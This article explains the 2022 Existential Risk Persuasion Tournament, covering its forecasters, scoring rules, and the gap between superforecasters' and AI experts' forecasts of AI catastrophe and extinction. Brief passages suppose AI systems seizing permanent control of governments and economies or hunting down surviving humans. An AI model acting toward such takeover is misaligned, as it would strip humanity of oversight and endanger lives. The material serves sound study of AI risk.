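# AI extinction forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the reasons forecasters gave

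## How the tournament worked and what it asked about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to human survival, including artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the probability of global catastrophe and human extinction by dates up to 2100, explained their reasoning in writing, and spent months trying to persuade one another. About half were specialists in the risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions.

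FRI is led by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert prediction for four decades. In a long interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger dated the idea for the tournament to the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table estimating the risk from each source. People cited the table widely, though it held one man's judgments about several fields. A number of people were also saying, after the fact, that they had seen the COVID-19 pandemic coming. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many informed people expected, but found only a poll that conference attendees had filled in quickly, some think-tank reports, and personal estimates in blogs and op-eds. These sources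 defined AI risk as anything from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone, so their numbers could not be compared.

A survey would have filled that gap, but the Forecasting Research Institute also wanted a debate. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, it wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and to test for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the hope was that people who know the subject and people who are good at prediction would converge on good numbers if brought together.

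### Who took part

The word "superforecaster" comes from an earlier contest. In the early 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had rival teams forecast events such as clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia or Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method for pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. The project achieved this partly by putting its best individual performers, the first superforecasters, together in elite teams.

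For the XPT, FRI recruited superforecasters, which it defined as experienced forecasters with a record of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. That record mostly covers political and economic questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

Experts were harder to define and find. FRI wrote to existential-risk organisations, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. The notice asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI then chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, which favoured AI specialists. The final 80 comprised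 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, plus 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

Karger called the experts a convenience sample because they were the ones willing to spend four months on the exercise, and he did not claim that they represent their fields. The sample skewed toward people with some contact with effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

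The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Several of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) own web pages, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reverse the totals and list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, repeats the reversed totals. They cannot be right, because her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI risk questions. The table also has 30 AI experts answering on catastrophe and 29 on extinction, which is nearly all the AI specialists recruited. The nuclear, climate and biology experts were asked the same AI questions, but the "AI expert" figures exclude them.

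FRI also put similar questions to members of the public in a separate survey. They took no part in the debate.

### The four stages

In the first stage, participants entered their probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's, which gave FRI a baseline for each person.

In the second stage, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The expert teams mixed people from all fields, so an AI researcher might share a team with a nuclear strategist and a climate scientist. Team members read one another's reasoning, revised their forecasts and answered a few more questions.

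Experts and superforecasters first worked together in the third stage, when FRI merged the teams and asked everyone to update their forecasts again. They communicated in writing on an online platform. One participant, commenting under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, described the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and said replies often took more than a week. By this point, experts were dropping out at a higher rate than superforecasters.

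In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and members could change their own once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

The order of the stages helped show why forecasts changed. If someone's forecast changed in the second stage, the cause was probably discussion among people of similar background, while a change in the third would point to the other camp's arguments. A single mixed discussion from the first day could not have separated these influences. The drawback was that the discussion between the camps, which FRI most wanted to observe, came late.

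FRI collected explanations as well as forecasts at every stage. Each team also wrote a rationale for each question, summarizing its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Karger put the total at more than five million words, which FRI's research assistants read to identify the main arguments. The arguments in the resulting summaries were therefore selected twice, first by the team member who wrote the rationale and then by the analyst who condensed it.

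Participants had limited time for AI extinction because it was one topic among dozens. All of them had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, counted 59 questions in all. (FRI counts 172, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question.) The organisers asked McCluskey to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more. A team that spent a month on AI extinction alone would have had to neglect most of its assignment.

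### The two questions about AI risk

FRI spent about six months on definitions and settled on two outcomes. Karger recalled giving forecasters about three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant.

*AI catastrophe* means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. In 2022, 10% of the world population was about 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

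*AI extinction* means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. With this threshold, forecasters don't have to argue about whether a few scattered survivors count. The threshold is so low that an AI-caused disaster that killed 99.9% of people would be a catastrophe, not an extinction, because eight million people would still be alive.

Participants estimated the probability of each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so a person's forecast for 2100 includes any risk they see before 2050 and cannot be lower than their forecast for 2050.

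Both definitions depend on how many people die, so they leave out a scenario that many people who worry about AI regard as central. If AI systems permanently took control of governments, armies and the economy but kept eight billion people alive and fed, humanity would have no say over its future, yet both XPT questions would resolve "no". Ord's term "existential catastrophe" would cover this case because he defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the tournament's. Other forecasters have asked directly about AI takeover. A low XPT forecast for extinction is therefore compatible with a high forecast for permanent loss of control, and comparing XPT numbers with estimates of "existential risk from AI" will overstate the disagreement by an unknown amount.

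Many of the shorter-run questions were also about AI. FRI asked what the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, how models would score on tests of mathematics and reading, and when an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers. It asked in what year an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist. It also asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Readers can use the answers to check whether people who disagreed about extinction also disagreed about the technology.

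The tournament did not include a question about how dangerous AI would be if it became very powerful. FRI asked this in a survey after the tournament closed, which 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or a transformation just as profound, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. A parallel pair of questions assumed transformative AI, which FRI defined using an economic criterion, a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous yearly peak. The survey questions did not define extinction, mention the 5,000 threshold or specify that AI had to be the cause, so the answers match the tournament's AI extinction forecasts only approximately.

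### Paying for forecasts about 2100

A forecasting tournament normally pays people for being right. For the questions that resolve soon, FRI did this. It held back part of its grant in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and it used a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula that makes honesty the best policy. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected penalty is

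*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe costs the forecaster money on average.

FRI also gave prizes for rationales, aiming to reward those that persuaded other participants and made their forecasts more accurate, not those that were only persuasive. It will be possible to tell the two apart on questions about 2024, but nobody can yet say whether persuasion moved the forecasts for 2100 in the right direction.

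Accuracy payments also fail for forecasts about 2100. Karger remarked that a $10 reward in 2100 motivates no one, and extinction would leave nobody to collect it. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. A person who gave extinction a 3% chance gave survival 97%, and a person who gave extinction 0.38% gave survival 99.62%, so survival would favour the second person by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

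FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), three months before the tournament began. They trace it to John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, in which entrants win by guessing which faces the other entrants will pick. In the basic version, the organiser randomly divides elite forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other team's median forecast. Scores are available within days, even for questions about the next century.

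On a long-run risk question, each XPT participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. Suppose, with invented figures, that the superforecasters' median for some risk is 0.5%, the experts' median is 4%, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points.

| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
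| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 |
| Ben | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0² + 3² = 9 |

Ana does much better. Her own forecast is far above both medians, but neither it nor later events affect her score. Ben predicts the superforecasters' median exactly but loses because he underestimates how worried the experts are. Squared penalties also work poorly at low probabilities. If Ana had predicted 0.01% for the superforecasters, one-fiftieth of their actual median, her penalty would have been about the same as for her prediction of 1%, which is only twice the median. Karger and colleagues list the choice of scoring rule among the hard problems of such a tournament because a rule has to reward fine distinctions below 1%.

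Hadshar describes the XPT's long-run forecasts as "incentivized" by reciprocal scoring. Karger explained more exactly to Rodriguez and Harris that participants earned money for their two predictions about other people, but not for their own long-run forecasts. FRI mainly reports these unpaid forecasts, including in its headline figures for AI extinction by 2100.

The 2022 design paper gives a game-theoretic reason why skill at predicting other people's forecasts should indicate skill at predicting events. If the other team's forecasters are careful and accurate, and the two teams cannot communicate, the best way to predict their median is to study the question carefully. Each team therefore reports its best estimate of the truth. This is one of several equilibria. The teams could also match each other by both answering 50% or giving a lazy first guess, so the organiser needs rules that discourage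 collusion and low effort. It also matters whose answers are being predicted. Karger conceded that someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex subject would do well to answer 50%.

There is some evidence that the method works on short-range questions. Karger and his co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group received no reward for accuracy, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. Both paid groups forecast more accurately than the unpaid one, and they did about equally well. But the researchers could soon check the answers to all the questions. Applying the result to 2100 means assuming that the people who best predict others' judgments about the distant future also forecast that future more accurately, and no experiment has tested this.

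The assumption is harder to defend in the XPT than in the basic design. The equilibrium argument requires forecasters to expect the other side to reason its way to the same answer, but XPT participants were predicting the forecasts of two camps and knew, at least by the third stage, that the camps disagreed. A superforecaster who thinks the AI experts are badly wrong should still predict the experts' wrong number, because that earns the better score. The score then measures how well someone understands the other camp, or simply how well they know their own. Members of a small community who have talked for years can predict one another without knowing anything special about AI. Karger and colleagues had themselves advised treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies" until their statistical worth is proven.

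## How far apart the forecasts were

The median AI expert in the XPT put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, was several times more likely than extinction. The table shows the medians that Hadshar reports, the ratio between the two groups' medians, and the gap in percentage points.

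| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.3 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.9 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

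Hadshar rounds the ratios for 2100 to about four for catastrophe and ten for extinction, but the medians give 5.6 and 7.9.

The AI experts' forecast for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but 8 times for 2100, while the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Both changes follow from when each group expected the danger. The forecasts are cumulative, so subtracting each one from the next gives a rough figure for the risk in the years between. Superforecasters put 0.35 of their 0.38 points after 2050. AI experts put 1.9 of their 3 points there and expected more than a third of the century's risk to come sooner. The superforecasters' 2030 forecast is so close to zero that even a small expert forecast is many times larger. For 2050 to 2100 alone, the experts' figure is only about five times the superforecasters', which brings the overall ratio down. The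 experts still add more points in every period, so the gap in points keeps widening.

The ratio of 200 deserves the least weight because it compares one chance in 5,000 with one in a million, and few people have any practice at telling one in a million from one in 100,000. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, in a comment under the institute's announcement of the results, said that researchers have done very little work on how people forecast low probabilities.

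Most of the eightfold gap between the groups' extinction forecasts for 2100 is already present in their forecasts for AI catastrophe, which differ by a factor of 5.6. An AI disaster that wiped out humanity would almost always pass the threshold for a catastrophe first, so dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. For 2100, the shares are about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, which differ by a factor of only 1.4. Doubts about whether AI could find and kill the last survivors therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about 2100. They could explain more of the disagreement about 2050, where the shares are 4% and 22% and account for a factor of about five in the 37-fold gap on extinction.

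### AI beside nuclear war and other risks

Superforecasters did not regard AI as the likeliest cause of mass death. Hadshar gives their medians for several sources of risk.

| Superforecasters' median | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
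| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Their median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 is 50 times their median for an AI catastrophe, and by 2100 it is still almost twice as high. For extinction, the nuclear median is ten times the AI median in 2030, but the AI median is higher by 2050 and five times as high by 2100. The medians for 2100 imply that fewer than 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. One possible reason, from a team's rationale that Hadshar quotes, is that nuclear strikes on cities would leave isolated groups of people around the globe. An AI that intended to kill people could go on looking for them.

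Disease is missing from the table because FRI's funders worried that detailed discussion of pandemics might help someone start one, so FRI asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in the closing survey. Adding the superforecasters' medians for the two kinds of pathogen gives 1.8% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.012% for extinction.

Forecasters gave the risk from all causes in a separate question, so it can be compared with the sum of the individual causes. For catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural causes add up to about 8%, close to their 9.05% for all causes. For extinction, they add up to only 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. Medians need not add up, and some forecasters may have left room for unlisted causes. People asked about human extinction in general may also answer 1% because it is the smallest percentage they normally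 use.

Experts gave higher totals. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert across all fields put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. It also found that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. A reader commenting under the announcement quoted the nuclear specialists' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The AI specialists' median for AI extinction was 7.9 times the superforecasters', so the relative gaps on the two subjects were nearly the same.

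The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher forecasts for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. Part of the gap on AI may therefore reflect a general disagreement about how fragile civilisation is. People who think a danger is serious may also be more likely to specialise in it, which would raise the experts' medians in every field.

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was lower than several well-known earlier estimates, while the AI experts' 3% fell among them. Ord had estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, although his definition covers more than extinction. In a poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the median was 5% for extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI failure that killed more than 95% of people at 1.9%. Hadshar also lists a much lower estimate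 of 0.0005% by 2120, from a writer named Fodor.

Hadshar also remarks that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the relative size of the risks and differed only on their absolute size, which holds for nuclear and natural risks but not for AI. Both put the risk from nuclear war ten to twenty times higher than natural risks. But Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 make it five times as dangerous.

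### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts differed much more than the two groups' medians, which were a factor of eight apart. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an analysis of FRI's raw data, covers 163 people's forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 and expresses them as risks per year. Converted back to risks over the whole period, the nonzero forecasts range from about one in 100 billion to about 92%. Their 5th percentile is about one in a million and their 95th is 37%, a difference of a factor of almost 400,000.

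Superforecasters gave most of the very low answers. Seven people gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, which would be odd for someone with a record of careful forecasting. The analysis suggests that these forecasters meant a probability too small to be worth specifying. The AI experts' forecasts were less scattered, but in FRI's data most of those for 2100 still ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty.

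The method of averaging has a large effect on the result when answers are this scattered. If 87 superforecasters put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001% and one put it at 20%, the mean would be 0.23%, more than 2,000 times the forecast that 87 of the 88 gave. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, is less sensitive to one high forecast, but a single zero makes it zero. The median has neither problem, because a zero counts only as one more low answer and 20% as one more high one.

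In the tournament's forecasts for 2100, with zeros removed, the mean annual risk is nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean. Someone could therefore make the same forecasts look alarming or reassuring by choosing which average to report. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used medians for its headline figures, and some evidence now supports that choice. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the median of participants' forecasts beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation on questions that have since resolved, though those questions concerned events a few years ahead.

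The median doesn't reflect how high the most worried forecasters' estimates were. If the most concerned tenth of superforecasters had raised their forecasts from 10% to 90%, the median would still have been 0.38%.

The median can also make the forecasters look more certain than they were. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction was only twice the lower end. Another explained that the interval describes how precisely the survey located the median, which depends on how many people gave answers near the middle. People at the extremes can disagree by a factor of a million without widening it. The interval also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

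The individual forecasts may also depend on the format in which people were asked to answer. In a separate survey of the public, FRI asked some people for the probability of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after showing the second group examples of very unlikely events. The second group's estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. The tournament asked for percentages. An FRI employee, replying to a commenter in a personal capacity, argued that the effect was probably weaker in the XPT because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This seems reasonable, but the commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker and still matter. If it affected experts more than superforecasters, it would explain some of the gap between them.

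### Where both groups would put extra money

Superforecasters put AI at or near the top of their priorities despite their low forecasts. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked everyone how they would divide three resources among the different risks: an extra $10,000, the working time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of each resource in both surveys, with one exception. In the closing survey, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

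The exception makes sense if superforecasters thought AI risk was neglected. The $10,000 and the researchers would add to existing efforts, so a forecaster could favour AI because others had already paid for work on nuclear weapons. In the $50 billion question, there are no existing efforts. AI's percentage share was smallest on that question in both groups and both surveys, which fits Hadshar's suggestion that forecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

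These answers show less agreement than they might seem to, because they only compare risks with one another. Two people could divide $10,000 identically even if one thought every risk was ten times as likely as the other did. None of the questions let participants spend the money on anything other than catastrophic risks, so a superforecaster could give AI the largest share and still think that society should spend very little on such risks.

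### How much of the gap concerns when AI arrives

One simple explanation for the gap would be that superforecasters expected powerful AI to come later. If AI able to kill everyone does not exist until 2150, it can't cause extinction by 2100, however badly it would behave. Superforecasters did expect it later, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the question. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians:

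| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (closing survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (closing survey) | 3.8% | 15% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Forecasters also gave a range meant to contain the true date with 90% probability. The median range was 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for AI experts. Both XPT groups expected advanced AI later than users of Metaculus, the main public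 forecasting site, whose median date when the XPT closed was 2028 for an easier definition and 2040 for a harder one.

Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. The closing survey had more respondents, but they answered without discussion and FRI did not pay them for accuracy. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so probably only some respondents had seen it when they answered.

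Superforecasters thought AGI would be much harder to reach than advanced AI. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. They thought transformative AI, which requires 15% growth in world output, would be even harder. The claim that "superforecasters had longer timelines" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of AI.

The closing survey also asked about extinction assuming that AI had arrived by 2070. The first row of the next table gives the tournament forecasts of only those who answered the survey, so it differs slightly from the full groups' medians. All the figures come from Hadshar.

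| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

If nearly all the danger comes from AGI that arrives by 2070, a person's forecast is approximately

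P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction given AGI by 2070).

The ratio between the groups is then also a product, one factor for arrival and one for danger after arrival. Assuming AGI removes the disagreement over arrival, and the ratio falls from 8.9 to 6. Arrival therefore contributed a factor of about 1.5, because 1.5 × 6 is roughly 8.9. Logarithms turn factors that multiply into shares that add up, so timing accounts for this share of the gap:

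1 − log 6 / log 8.9 ≈ 0.18.

That is roughly a fifth. With transformative AI the ratio falls to 3, and the same calculation gives 0.50, or half.

The forecasters' answers to the survey's direct questions about arrival provide a check on the calculation. The AI experts gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, which is 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13% and matches the factor required. For transformative AI, the experts' 15% is 3.9 times the superforecasters' 3.8%, somewhat more than the required factor of 3.

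The estimate of a fifth has better support than the estimate of a half. Multiplying the medians for AGI gives 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for AI experts, about 60% of what each group forecast for AI extinction overall. Multiplying the medians for transformative AI gives 0.04% and 0.45%, about a fifth of each group's forecast. On those figures, both groups placed most of the extinction risk in futures where the economy had not passed the growth test by 2070. Futures that pass the test may be safer, since a year of record growth suggests that AI is still producing things people want.

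Even the fifth is only a rough guide, because multiplying a group's median probabilities may not give its median overall forecast. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 5%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of extinction given AGI at 20%, 2% and 1%, their overall forecasts are 1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, with a median of 0.5%. Multiplying the two separate medians, 10% and 2%, gives 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

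The comparison also rests on a few round numbers. With 23 AI experts, the median is the twelfth answer, and one or two different respondents could have moved it. Many people write 1% when they mean "small". If the superforecasters' median given AGI had been 0.8% instead of 1%, timing would account for less than a tenth of the gap, and at 1.5%, more than a third.

A more serious problem is that the survey did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Because the question began with AGI, respondents probably took it to be about extinction caused by AI, but their answers cannot confirm this. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, the same figure they later gave on the assumption of AGI. The median for experts from all fields was 6%, the same figure AI experts gave on that assumption. If respondents took the question literally, these figures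 would imply that AGI adds nothing to the risk of extinction.

Some of the answers contradict each other. Superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, but when FRI asked about the same level of growth by 2100, they gave 3%. AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. A forecaster who had compared the two questions could not have given a lower probability for the later date, and Hadshar describes the views as inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts of all kinds, the figures were 36% and 61%.

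Forecasts of whether Bostrom would affirm the arrival of AGI are consistent with the estimate of a fifth, although only five AI experts answered that question. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that he would do so by 2100, and AI experts gave 87%. A difference that small would explain very little of the eightfold gap in extinction risk by the same date. The difference for 2030 would explain more of that year's gap, since superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm AGI by then and AI experts gave 9%.

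The two groups also seem to have disagreed about how soon after its arrival AGI would cause extinction. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median risk rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. This narrowed the ratio between the medians from 6 to 2.3. AI experts apparently expected that if AGI was going to kill everyone, it would usually do so within a few decades, whereas superforecasters put most of their risk after 2100.

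## Written arguments about whether AI could arrive and kill almost everyone

The main record of the forecasters' reasoning is the rationales their teams wrote. Hadshar quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, on AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The teams often attributed an argument to "some team members" without saying how many, whether they were superforecasters or AI experts, or what probabilities they gave. Team 337 divided its members into optimists and pessimists without saying how many were in each group. The rationales are therefore good evidence of which arguments came up, but not of how many people believed them or whether they changed anyone's forecast.

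Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants wrote about a million words on AI risk, but the published selection is uneven. Hadshar quotes team 341 more than any other team and team 340 only a few times. Some teams used the same text for both questions, so it is unclear which outcome they had in mind. Team 343 listed the idea that an AI might cool the planet to suit its computers as a reason for a lower forecast, although it supports a higher one. In a comment reproduced under Hadshar's post, one participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A few active members could shape a team's rationale, even though every member's forecast counted equally toward the median.

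### Whether AI would become powerful enough

Many people with low forecasts doubted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, would lead to AGI. Team 337 recorded the view that current research was "a dead end for AGI". Team 340 thought that AGI would take at least one paradigm shift, and probably several, and that nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come.

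People with high forecasts replied that no breakthrough might be necessary. Models had been improving steadily as developers added computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, and might simply continue to improve. In the rationales that Hadshar quotes on AI timelines, team 343 set out both this hypothesis and a good objection to it. Earlier methods in AI also improved quickly before reaching their limits, and growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. The standard S-shaped curve shows why:

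*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* the early growth rate and *m* the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve is almost exactly *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)). A second curve with a ceiling ten times as high has the same early path if its midpoint comes (ln 10)/*k* years later. If performance doubles every year early on, the delay is only 3.3 years. Early data can't distinguish the two curves. Neither the rapid progress up to 2022 nor the failure of earlier methods therefore showed whether the current method would reach human level.

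Team 341 named two more specific obstacles, data and money. The data was limited because people have not digitised most human behaviour. On money, the team cited a note by the research group AI Impacts and wrote that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its earlier rate, it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' total budgets. This was a good reason to expect spending to grow more slowly, but a weaker one to expect progress to stop, because better chips and algorithms also improve AI.

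The same team expected attacks to delay AGI and sometimes reverse its development. It listed hostile states, protesters and criminals as likely attackers, who could corrupt training data or sabotage data centres. But an AI that attackers can corrupt may also be more dangerous, so it is unclear whether this argument should lower a forecast of catastrophe.

Inaccurate past predictions were another reason for doubt. Several teams mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts for 2019 had been too optimistic, and team 340 wanted to discount AI experts' predictions generally. McCluskey, the superforecaster, thought this was the wrong lesson, because he believed the field had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it. In a passage that a commenter quotes under Hadshar's post, he says he can still see why people who follow AI through headlines would notice 75 years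 of hype, with success always about 30 years away.

Team 344 supported the high side with examples such as the language model PaLM and AlphaCode, which writes programs. It guessed that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022. Team 341 pointed out that other forecasters were moving their dates for AGI closer. As one example, it cited surveys of AI researchers, which put human-level AI 45 years away (in 2061) when conducted in 2016 and 37 years away (in 2059) when conducted in 2022. The team described this as a reduction of eight years, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date was only two years earlier.

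People with high forecasts also argued that AI could speed up its own development. Once a system could do AI research, it could help to build a better system, which would do the research faster still. Team 338 guessed that this would begin after computing power had grown by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude, or algorithms had improved by an equivalent amount. If computing power doubled every year from 2022, that growth would take 17 to 50 years, so the process could begin between 2039 and 2072. Both groups' median dates for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, fall within that range.

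Some arguments for late dates were more about the wording of the questions than the technology. Team 338 noted that researchers might lose interest in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in the advanced AI question, in which case a dangerous system could exist without meeting the definition. Some of its members put the upper end of their range at "never" because they thought humanity had more than a 5% chance of going extinct first. Team 343 added that an AGI might cause the extinction, so nobody would be left to run the tests. A forecaster could therefore give a late date for advanced AI and still be worried.

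Despite these arguments, the two groups disagreed far less about specific AI achievements than about economic growth. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 15% before 2100 was 25%, compared with 2.75% for superforecasters. Karger considered this gap key to the disagreement about risk, since superforecasters may have expected society to absorb impressive AI gradually. But only five AI experts answered the growth question in the tournament, and the gap shrank to two percentage points in the larger closing survey.

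McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. That guess is compatible with the rough estimate that timing explains between a fifth and a half of the gap on extinction. Later events have not shown either group to be the better judge overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

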